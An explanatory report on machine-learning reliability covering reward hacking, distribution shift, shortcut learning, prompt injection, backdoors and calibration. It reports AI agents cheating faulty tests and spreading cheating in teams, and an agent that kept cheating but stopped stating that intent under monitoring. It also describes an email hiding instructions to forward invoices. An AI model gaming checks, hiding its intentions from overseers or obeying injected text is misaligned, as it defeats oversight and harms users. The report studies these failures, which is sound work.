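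Training can also spread habits that no one rewards, provided they already appear in some of the model's attempts. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait spreads when it is correlated with reproductive success. For example, if two of four attempts pass, each passing attempt might have an advantage of +1 and each failing attempt −1. If the model thinks about the grader in both passing attempts and one failing attempt, the advantages of those three attempts add up to +1, so the habit becomes more common even though the checker doesn't test for it.

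*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, December 2026) presents a related framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. One such argument, from an earlier essay called *Physics of RL*, is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 tasks. If they all come from one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced 1,000 times. If each task comes from a different environment, such a trick can be reinforced at most once, but the general strategy of working out what the grader checks and satisfying it can still be reinforced 1,000 times. In the essay's simplified mathematical model, enough variety could make reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at the start.

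A model trained on varied tasks can learn to do what each task asks or to give whatever answer the checker will accept. Both strategies work across tasks, so variety alone does not favour the second. They earn different rewards only when the checker is wrong. Varied training is the standard way to prevent narrow tricks, but if some of the added tasks have faulty checkers, it may replace those tricks with a general habit of satisfying the checker.

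### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams can also pick up cheating from each other, with no further training. Sumer Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six commercial models, and also tested two open models. The agents had to solve programming problems with a faulty test. They could pass it only by cheating, which their instructions forbade, but they could instead submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault.

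When agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid also put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

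Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw those cheats then cheated themselves. An agent may treat acceptance as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows it how to pass the test. Cheating also carried over to new problems within a conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate fell to 39%.

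Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But on the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Susceptibility also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and gave every agent a faulty test, so the percentages are not estimates of how often agents cheat in ordinary work. They show that testing one agent alone can greatly understate how often the same model cheats in a team.

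### Which remedies have worked

Warning agents about the fault reduced cheating in Vaid's experiments. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. But when the warning came after the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated.

Punishing a model for cheating during training is riskier, because the model may learn to hide its intentions. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment in which a second model read an agent's reasoning and penalised any intention to cheat. Under strong training pressure, the agent kept cheating but stopped writing down that it planned to. Developers can also tell a model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it does not teach the model to disobey. Højmark and colleagues report that this helps only partly.

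The company Goodfire tried penalising signals inside the network instead of the written reasoning. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment that gave models mathematics puzzles and a file of answers, with instructions not to open the file. After ordinary training, the models opened it almost every time. Goodfire says its method sharply reduces cheating, but has tested it only on models about 1/300 the size of the leading ones.

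OpenAI added a small amount of training that rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training*, the model improved on 44 of 53 tests, which covered deception, flattery, reward hacking and health advice. Training on health conversations alone improved results on reward hacking, so good behavior can also carry over from one subject to another.

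The newest models cheat less on at least one test. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports cheating rates from the security company Gray Swan across 25 scenarios: 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and more than 10% for models from several other developers. Even at the lowest rate, an agent with 1,000 chances to cheat each day would cheat about eight times a day.

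### What a passed test is worth

Even a low rate of cheating can make test results misleading on hard tasks. Suppose an agent honestly solves 90 out of 100 easy tasks and cheats the test on a fifth of the rest. It passes 92 tasks, only 2% of them by cheating. If it honestly solves just 10 out of 100 hard tasks and again cheats on a fifth of the rest, it passes 28, 64% of them by cheating. A user who relies on the test will be misled most often on the tasks where the agent most needs checking. Extra tests that the agent can't see or alter would catch many of these cases, provided they don't share the first test's flaw.

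A model's high score in mathematics or programming is weak evidence that it will do well at tasks without a test, such as planning business strategy or writing a difficult letter. Some of the skill may carry over, as the switching skill did in the chest experiment, but RLVR has selected for work that passes a checker. A firm that wants to use an agent for tasks without a test needs to have people grade a sample of the agent's work.

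## Why networks fail on inputs unlike their training data

Grading a sample of an agent's work shows how accurate the agent is on that kind of work. If the work later changes, accuracy can change too, usually for the worse. How far it falls depends on what has changed and on which features of the training data the network relies on.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Suppose the training cases come from a distribution P and the cases in use come from another, Q. Each case has an input x and a right answer y, and its probability has two factors:

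P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how often an input x occurs, and P(y | x) is how often y is the right answer for x. A distribution shift can change either factor.

Sometimes a network's inputs change while the correct answers stay the same. For example, conservationists photograph wildlife with automatic cameras and use networks to identify the animals. A camera at a new site takes pictures with new angles, lighting and backgrounds, so a deer looks different there than in the training images.

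Sometimes only the mix of groups changes, as when a classifier tested mostly on daytime photographs goes to a customer who takes half of theirs at night. Users can predict the effect of this kind of shift from old test results, as long as they have a separate result for each group:

accuracy under Q = sum over groups of (group's share of Q × accuracy on that group)

The relation between input and answer can also change. Suppose a network has learned from past cases which firms must register for sales tax, and the government then raises the turnover threshold from 85,000 to 90,000. A firm with a turnover of 87,000 no longer has to register, although its records are the same. High accuracy on old cases doesn't help. The network needs new examples or the new rule as part of its input.

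Theory gives only a weak guarantee about a network's accuracy when cases come from a distribution Q instead of the training distribution P. Accuracy under P and Q differs by at most d(P, Q), the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of cases. If d is 0.05, a network that scores 90% under P scores at least 85% under Q. But photographs from two camera sites may have no background in common, in which case d is close to 1 and the bound allows almost any accuracy under Q.

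### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing. It had learned to classify the pictures by the position of the shape rather than its appearance, and both rules fit the training data equally well.

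Photographs contain many such cues. Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels. In training, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand, but in use each animal is equally likely to be on either. The animal's shape is clear in 80% of the photographs, and a network that goes by shape is right on 99% of those. In the other 20% the shape is blurred, and it is right on 70%. If the quality of the picture has nothing to do with the background, three possible networks would score as follows:

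| What the network uses | Accuracy on a test like the training data | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 50% |
| Shape only | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Shape if clear, background if blurred | 98.2% | 89.2% |

The network that combines the cues has the best test score, because in training the background predicts the animal better than a blurred shape does. Gradient descent therefore tends towards this network, and a developer comparing test scores would choose it. In use, its error rate rises from 1.8% to 10.8%, and the network that ignores the background does better. Adding photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass to the training data would help, because the background would then predict the animal less well. More photographs of the same kind would not help, since the background would still match the animal 95% of the time.

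Networks also learn such cues when they don't need them. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies easy tasks on which simple classifiers should have succeeded, and traces their failures to a geometric and a statistical imbalance that a misleading cue creates in the data. For example, suppose the shape is always clear and always right, while the background matches the label 95% of the time. In the first step of gradient descent, the weight on each cue grows in proportion to how well the cue agrees with the label. That is 1 for shape and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for background, so the background gets almost as much weight. As the classifier becomes more confident, the gradients shrink and training slows, leaving much of that weight in place. If a tree later hides most of a cow, the classifier may label the image based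 on the background.

Several datasets now test for this directly. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses one called UrbanCars, in which the background and a nearby object each have a 95% correlation with the type of car. If each cue matches 95% of the time independently of the other, only 25 training images in 10,000 have both cues wrong. *SpurAudio* (2026) found the same problem in sound classifiers that learn a new class from one or five labelled recordings. Their accuracy fell when the background noise no longer matched the class, and fell further when it matched the examples of a different class.

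Geirhos and colleagues warned in 2020 that larger datasets alone would not remove shortcuts, since a large dataset can have the same biases as a small one. Researchers have since designed many training methods to make networks ignore misleading cues. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites studies finding that none of these methods consistently beats ordinary training on the standard benchmarks.

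### Equal test scores, different results in use

If the background in the cow example had matched the animal 93.2% of the time, the background-only and shape-only networks would have had the same test score. In use, one would still have been right half the time and the other 93.2% of the time. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data from P. For two such networks f and g,

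R(f) ≈ R(g) under P, but R(f) and R(g) may be far apart under Q

where R is the average loss on new cases. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used during training. All of them scored close to 75.9% on the standard test, but their scores varied far more on corrupted images.

Networks that are equally accurate on familiar medical images can differ greatly in accuracy on images from a new hospital. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained networks to find tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals, then tested them on slides from another hospital, where the staining and imaging were different. Networks that were 95% accurate on slides from the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from the new one. Much of this variation remained when the researchers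 averaged each model's results over ten training runs. Randomly altering the training images reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

The cue a network learns to use can depend on details that nobody chose with the task in mind. In *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) combined ordinary photographs with an artificial signal that also revealed the answer. A plain fully connected network always used the artificial signal, which was the simpler cue. Two convolutional networks used the signal when it was encoded in one way, but ignored it and used the photographs when it was encoded in another, even though this gave a lower test score. Networks therefore don't always prefer the simplest rule, and which rule they will learn is hard to predict.

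In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained several networks on the same data and penalised them for relying on the same features. In a test with questions about pictures, three of the networks gave the same answers to most questions but used different parts of the image. If a developer can produce several such networks, the data do not determine how to do the task. Someone must then choose between the networks using other information, such as labelled examples from where the network will be used or an expert's knowledge of which features matter. Teney and colleagues conclude that no one can make this choice from the ordinary test score without further assumptions.

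### Accuracy on the line

In many cases, though, the ordinary test score is a good guide to which model will do best under shift. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, tested each on data like its training data and on shifted data, and plotted one accuracy against the other. For many shifts the points fell close to a straight line:

probit(accuracy under Q) = a × probit(accuracy under P) + b

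The probit converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. For example, if a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 84.1% accuracy under P has 69.1% under Q, and a model with 97.7% has 93.3%. The second model is more accurate under both, but it fails almost three times as often under shift as on familiar cases (6.7% against 2.3%).

The fit was often very close. For a new ImageNet test set built by nearly the same procedure as the original, the line explained 99.6% of the variation across 219 models. It explained 98.4% for satellite images from later years. For wildlife cameras at new sites, it explained 88% among models pretrained on ImageNet but only 54% among models trained from scratch. Old methods such as nearest-neighbour classification were on the same line as deep networks in the tests that included both. Training for longer or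 on more data of the same kind moved a model along the line, not above it.

Researchers call a model's distance above the line its effective robustness. In the illustration, a model with 84.1% accuracy under P and 80% under Q is 10.9 points above the 69.1% that the line predicts. A model can do better under shift by being more accurate in general or by losing less accuracy than other models when the cases change, and effective robustness separates the two.

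### Where the line reverses

The line describes averages over all the shifted cases, and Salaudeen and colleagues found that these averages can hide large groups of cases on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. They trained up to 4,200 models on each of several datasets, then used a search program to look for such groups. To guard against chance findings, they checked each group on models that had not been used in the search.

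For chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images. On a subset of 55,000 of them it was −0.60. Models that improved overall did worse on patients with disorders of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest area. The size of the largest set with a correlation of about −0.3 or below varied a great deal:

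| Shifted data | Cases | Largest set where the line reverses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Wildlife photographs, new camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Average accuracy can rise even when accuracy falls on most of the data. Suppose one model is right on 80% of the cases in a group that makes up 77% of the data, and on 50% of the rest. A second model is right on 78% of that group and 80% of the rest. Overall accuracy rises from 73.1% to 78.5%, although the second model is less accurate on the larger group.

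The search picked cases because the line reversed on them, so these figures describe the largest such set it could find. A natural group of patients might show a weaker effect or none. Difficulty alone does not explain the result, because the correlation was close to zero on the cases that models most often got wrong. A person could also see a pattern in the wildlife set. It contained bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the pictures left out showed bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight.

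Without labels for its new cases, a firm can't measure a model's accuracy on any group. Several methods estimate accuracy from the model's outputs alone. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that they fail on datasets whose groups have strong misleading cues, where shortcuts are most likely to have reduced accuracy. They worked much better on groups without such cues, where the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of models was between 0.64 and 0.79.

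### Does broad pretraining teach models to generalise?

The research on shortcuts and straight lines mostly concerned networks trained on one fairly narrow dataset. Developers have since moved to pretraining on much of the web, which has made models far more robust on the older tests. An early example was CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions and released in 2021. Versions of CLIP trained on a public web dataset were less accurate than ImageNet networks on ImageNet photographs but more accurate on sketches and other drawings of the same objects, so they had high effective robustness.

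Broad training data may help a model either by teaching it features that work on unfamiliar inputs or by covering so many kinds of input that few are still unfamiliar. Either would help users whose cases are common on the web, but users with rare or new cases benefit only if the model has learned to generalise.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP does well because its training data contains images similar to the test pictures. CLIP recognised 69% of the test sketches that had a near-duplicate in its training data, but only 35% of those without a close match. The researchers then removed from a set of about 200 million web images every image that was more similar to a test picture than anything in ImageNet was. This put the test pictures as far from CLIP's training data as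 they were from an ImageNet network's. When they retrained CLIP on the remaining images, its accuracy fell only slightly, so it had not simply memorised near-copies of the test pictures.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reached a less favourable conclusion. Removing near-copies of the test sketches had left many other sketches in the training data. The researchers labelled thousands of images by hand and trained a classifier to separate photographs from drawings, paintings and similar pictures. At least 6.4% of the images left in the 2023 experiment's training data were drawings of some kind, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. They then trained CLIP on 57 million photographs, with drawings filtered out, and it did much worse on drawings.

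The two experiments are compatible because CLIP generalised to new combinations of familiar content and style, but much less well to a new style. It could recognise a sketch of a guitar without having seen a similar one, but it needed to have seen other sketches. Current models are larger than CLIP and train on more varied data, so they may generalise further. Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on them without access to the training data and enough computing power to retrain the model.

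### Removing the strongest storms

Weather models allow a cleaner test, because their training data are public and storms have a measured strength. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) trained a weather network called FourCastNet on five versions of the global record for 1979 to 2015, five times each from different random starting points. It then tested all 25 networks on the 20 Category 5 tropical cyclones, the strongest kind, from 2018 to 2023. The study measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In these data, Category 5 means below 970 hectopascals (hPa).

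| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Full record | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong storms kept | About the same |
| All Category 3–5 storms removed | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms removed from one ocean region only | Well below 970 hPa for many storms in that region |

The networks trained on data with only weaker storms could not extrapolate to stronger ones. When the researchers started a forecast from a storm stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they forecast a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and nothing indicated that the forecast was unreliable. Networks trained with a random quarter of the data removed did well, so the smaller amount of data was not the cause.

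Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because the networks trained without strong storms were about as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms. A storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are common in the training data, but its strength depends on conditions that are rare.

Knowledge did transfer between oceans. Networks trained on strong storms from the Atlantic but not the western Pacific forecast strong Pacific storms much better than networks trained on none anywhere. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on everything. Strong storms outside the tropics can have central pressure just as low, but training on them did not help, which Sun and colleagues attribute to their different physics.

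*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a real event. In April 2024 the area around Dubai had 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, almost twice the local maximum of 33 mm in the training data. GraphCast and AIFS, a model from the European weather centre, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third model, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less than 33 mm. The researchers' experiments suggest that GraphCast and AIFS had learned from the many storms of the same type in the training data that brought as much rain or more to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. The researchers found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms. This evidence is less direct than the cyclone experiment, because retraining the models from scratch without the similar storms would have been too expensive.

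Both studies suggest that whether a case is "new" depends on how one describes it. The Dubai storm, for example, was unprecedented for Dubai but ordinary for a storm of its type. To judge whether a network will cope with a new case, a user should therefore check whether the training data contained the same process at the same strength in any location.

Newer weather models fit this account. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, a Google DeepMind model, forecast the storm's position better than the European centre's physics-based system for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025. FGN and another leading AI model still tended to underestimate the strongest winds. In a test on earlier storms, one AI model had better average scores around cyclones than a rival but a larger error in peak winds, so even an average over storms alone can hide the failure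 that matters most. Adding suitable cases to the training data seems to help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a global model, also trained on a dedicated cyclone database, that forecast storm strength better than specialised regional models.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Teney and colleagues describe attacks as an extreme case of inputs from outside the training distribution. An attacker in effect chooses Q to make the system fail, whereas the changes in input caused by a storm or a different hospital are not deliberate.

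Tiny changes to a picture can make a network fail. Suppose one unit multiplies each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 × 224 picture by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, then adds up the results. Colour values run from 0 to 1. An attacker who raises the values with positive weights by 0.01 and lowers the rest by 0.01 increases the total by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 15. A person would hardly notice the difference. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.04. A network can therefore be very robust to random noise and still fail when someone calculates the changes to mislead it.

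Language agents are sensitive to wording even when no one is attacking them. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and others, reports on tests of 14 leading models. Agents often coped well when a tool failed or returned a garbled reply, but rewording a request without changing its meaning could make them fail or take a different action. An attacker can search for such wordings.

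Agents also read material written by strangers, such as web pages, emails and shared documents. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material. For example, the attacker might use white text on a white background in an email to instruct the recipient's AI assistant to forward all recent invoices to another address. The model receives the user's request and the email as one sequence of tokens, any of which can influence what it does next. Developers train models to obey the user and treat the email only as information, but this learned behavior, like any other, can fail on unfamiliar inputs.

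Attackers can also plant examples in the training data that link a secret phrase to a particular behaviour. Such a backdoor is a deliberate shortcut. Ordinary test cases don't contain the phrase, so the model's test score doesn't reveal the backdoor.

A failure rate measured on ordinary requests is a poor guide to the risk of attack. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past a model's training. An ordinary user will probably never write such a wording, but an attacker whose program tries 50,000 independent wordings has a 99% chance of finding at least one. The attacker can then use it repeatedly, perhaps against every application that shares the model.

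The harm from a successful attack depends on what the agent can do. An assistant that can read email but not send anything cannot forward the invoices, whatever instructions an email contains.

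## Why a model can be wrong without signalling it

The weather networks trained on data without strong storms badly underestimated Hurricane Lee, and nothing in their output indicated a problem. Users can cope with a fairly high failure rate if a model flags the cases it is likely to get wrong, because they can check those cases or send them to a person. Most networks attach a confidence score to each answer, but the score is often high when the answer is wrong.

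### Where confidence comes from

The last layer of a classifier gives each possible answer a score. The network turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, using the same formula that produces attention weights. Suppose a network can classify pictures only as "cat", "dog" or "horse", and someone shows it a lorry. The three probabilities still have to add up to 1. If the lorry scores 5 for "horse" and 0 for the others, the network assigns "horse" a probability of 99%. The formula compares the scores and doesn't measure how unfamiliar the picture is.

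A language model gives every token a probability, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. That number reflects uncertainty about both the facts and the wording. If a model always names Paris, but writes "Paris" half the time and "It is Paris" the other half, each version has a probability of only 50%. Users can also ask the model how sure it is, but the reply is also generated text and can be wrong.

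A confidence score can be good in two separate ways, calibration and discrimination. Suppose three models answer the same ten questions, and each gets seven right:

| Model | Confidence | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% on all ten answers | Perfect | 0.50 |
| Sorted | 100% on five answers, all right; 40% on the other five, two of them right | Perfect | 0.86 |
| Inflated | 99% on the seven right answers, 95% on the three wrong ones | Poor | 1.00 |

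The discrimination figure, known as AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The flat model is perfectly calibrated, but its score of 0.50 means that its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than a coin toss. The inflated model has an average confidence of 98% and is right 70% of the time, yet a user who had learned to distrust any answer below 97% would catch all three errors.

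The usual measure of poor calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers group answers of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The error is 0.28 for the inflated model if all its answers fall in one group, and 0 for the flat and sorted models.

### Why pretraining produces confident falsehoods

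A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They argue that pretraining would cause such errors even if every sentence in the training data were true, because producing only valid text is at least as hard as classifying text as valid or invalid.

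Their proof turns a language model into a classifier. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, and let |V| and |E| be their sizes.

1. Make a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random from E.
2. Classify a statement as valid if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
3. Each error that passes as valid has a share of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model would write it with a probability above 1/|E|, at least twice as often.
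4. Each valid statement that fails has too low a probability. A calibrated model still gives the low-rated statements the right total probability, so if valid statements are few compared with errors, most of that total goes to errors.

Adding up both kinds of mistake gives

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration. For the statements to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|E|, δ is the gap between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the training distribution.

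If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training data, one date is valid and the other 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half the test. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0 = 99.7%, which is how often a randomly chosen date would be wrong.

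Pretraining keeps δ small because gradient descent tends to scale the model's high probabilities up or down together if doing so would lower the loss. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate, but it would predict text very badly. The result therefore applies to models that imitate text well and does not make hallucination inevitable for every AI system. For example, a system that combined a database of answers with a calculator could decline every question outside its range.

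### Facts that appear once

The same paper derives a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model has no information about birthdays it never saw, and an estimate that Alan Turing devised for a different problem indicates how common those are. When many items in a sample appear only once, many more are probably missing from it, and the share of the sample made up of one-off items estimates how often the next item will be new.

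The exact theorem, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of one-off facts, K is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. With s = 20%, K = 364, no miscalibration and 100 million examples, the floor is 18%. With 10,000 examples the third term alone is 90%, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

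Models rarely get a capital city wrong because capitals appear in the data many times, and they rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns. Other errors don't involve obscure facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted correctly.

The theory covers less than its reputation suggests. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, by Kalai and Vempala, defined truth by the training documents alone, so a model trained on Wikipedia counted as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version lets the analyst define errors in any way, provided the training data contain none. It still treats the right answers as random and unrelated, although real facts often come with clues, such as a surname that suggests a nationality.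 It also can't predict how often a finished product hallucinates, because developers train models further after pretraining and often let them search the web.

### Why tests reward a guess

Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but the usual way of grading works against it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs a penalty L:

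| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | Guess |
| 1 | 0.3 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 | "I don't know" |
| 3 | 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 | "I don't know" |
| 9 | 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6.0 | "I don't know" |

If a test gives one point for a right answer, deducts L points for a wrong one and gives zero for "I don't know", a guess with probability p of being right raises the expected score only if p − (1 − p) × L is above zero. This means that p must exceed L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, guessing is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. With no penalty, any guess that has a chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining.

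A later version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, published in *Nature*), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. A developer who ranked the two by accuracy would still choose o4-mini.

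It is harder to show that such incentives cause hallucination. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models, taken from before and after the later stages of training. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% before those stages and 56.7% after. Asking for citations made the later versions invent far more of them and the three original base models invent fewer. But Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would be largest where the incentive to invent a source was strongest, and it was not. Models that have learned to follow instructions may invent citations because the user asked for some. Separating the two explanations would require changing the reward during training, and Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven". The grader, a language model that looked up citations on the web, also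 failed to confirm some real works during part of the study, so some of the rates are too high.

### What later training does to calibration

Training a model on right and wrong answers can ruin its calibration. Suppose that, given the evidence, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. Next-token prediction has the lowest loss when the model gives A and B those same probabilities. A model that answers in those proportions is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while one that always answers A is right 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore raises accuracy by moving the model towards always answering A. The model's probability for A approaches 100%, though A is still right only 60% of the time, so the token probabilities no longer show the uncertainty.

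Most measurements show that calibration gets worse when a model is trained further after pretraining. OpenAI's plots show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested several open models on 22,267 factual questions. The base models made between 38 and 104 high-confidence errors each. After further training, the expected calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Models also assigned probabilities of 95% or more to invented answers.

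The reward used in training may be part of the reason a model doesn't signal its errors. When a second model supplies the reward by imitating human preferences, it often favours confident replies whether or not they are right, according to research reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). The same review reports that, after training with such a reward, the confidence a model states in words can be better calibrated than its token probabilities. Models are also significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it, according to a finding cited in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026).

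The damage is at least partly reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took a small Qwen model that had already been through reinforcement learning and trained it further in several ways on the same data. More reinforcement learning raised accuracy but barely changed discrimination, which is how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.809 against 0.806). Training the model to imitate correct examples, including judgements of its own answers, restored good calibration. A developer who wants useful confidence scores therefore has to train for them and measure them separately from accuracy.

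### Whether more accurate models abstain better

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that penalises wrong answers and not abstentions. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

A model that never answers has a rate of 0%, so the figure means little without the accuracy beside it. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 68% of questions right. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The published figures are enough to work out how two of these models dealt with the questions:

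| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also almost five times as many wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good.

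None of the three most accurate entries was among the three with the lowest hallucination rates. The same was true in April 2026 on an older version of the test, when Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate, at 57%, and a version of Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. Results for the leaders alone can't establish how accuracy and abstention are related across all models, but they show that the most accurate model is not always the one that best recognises its own errors.

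### Answering only some of the questions

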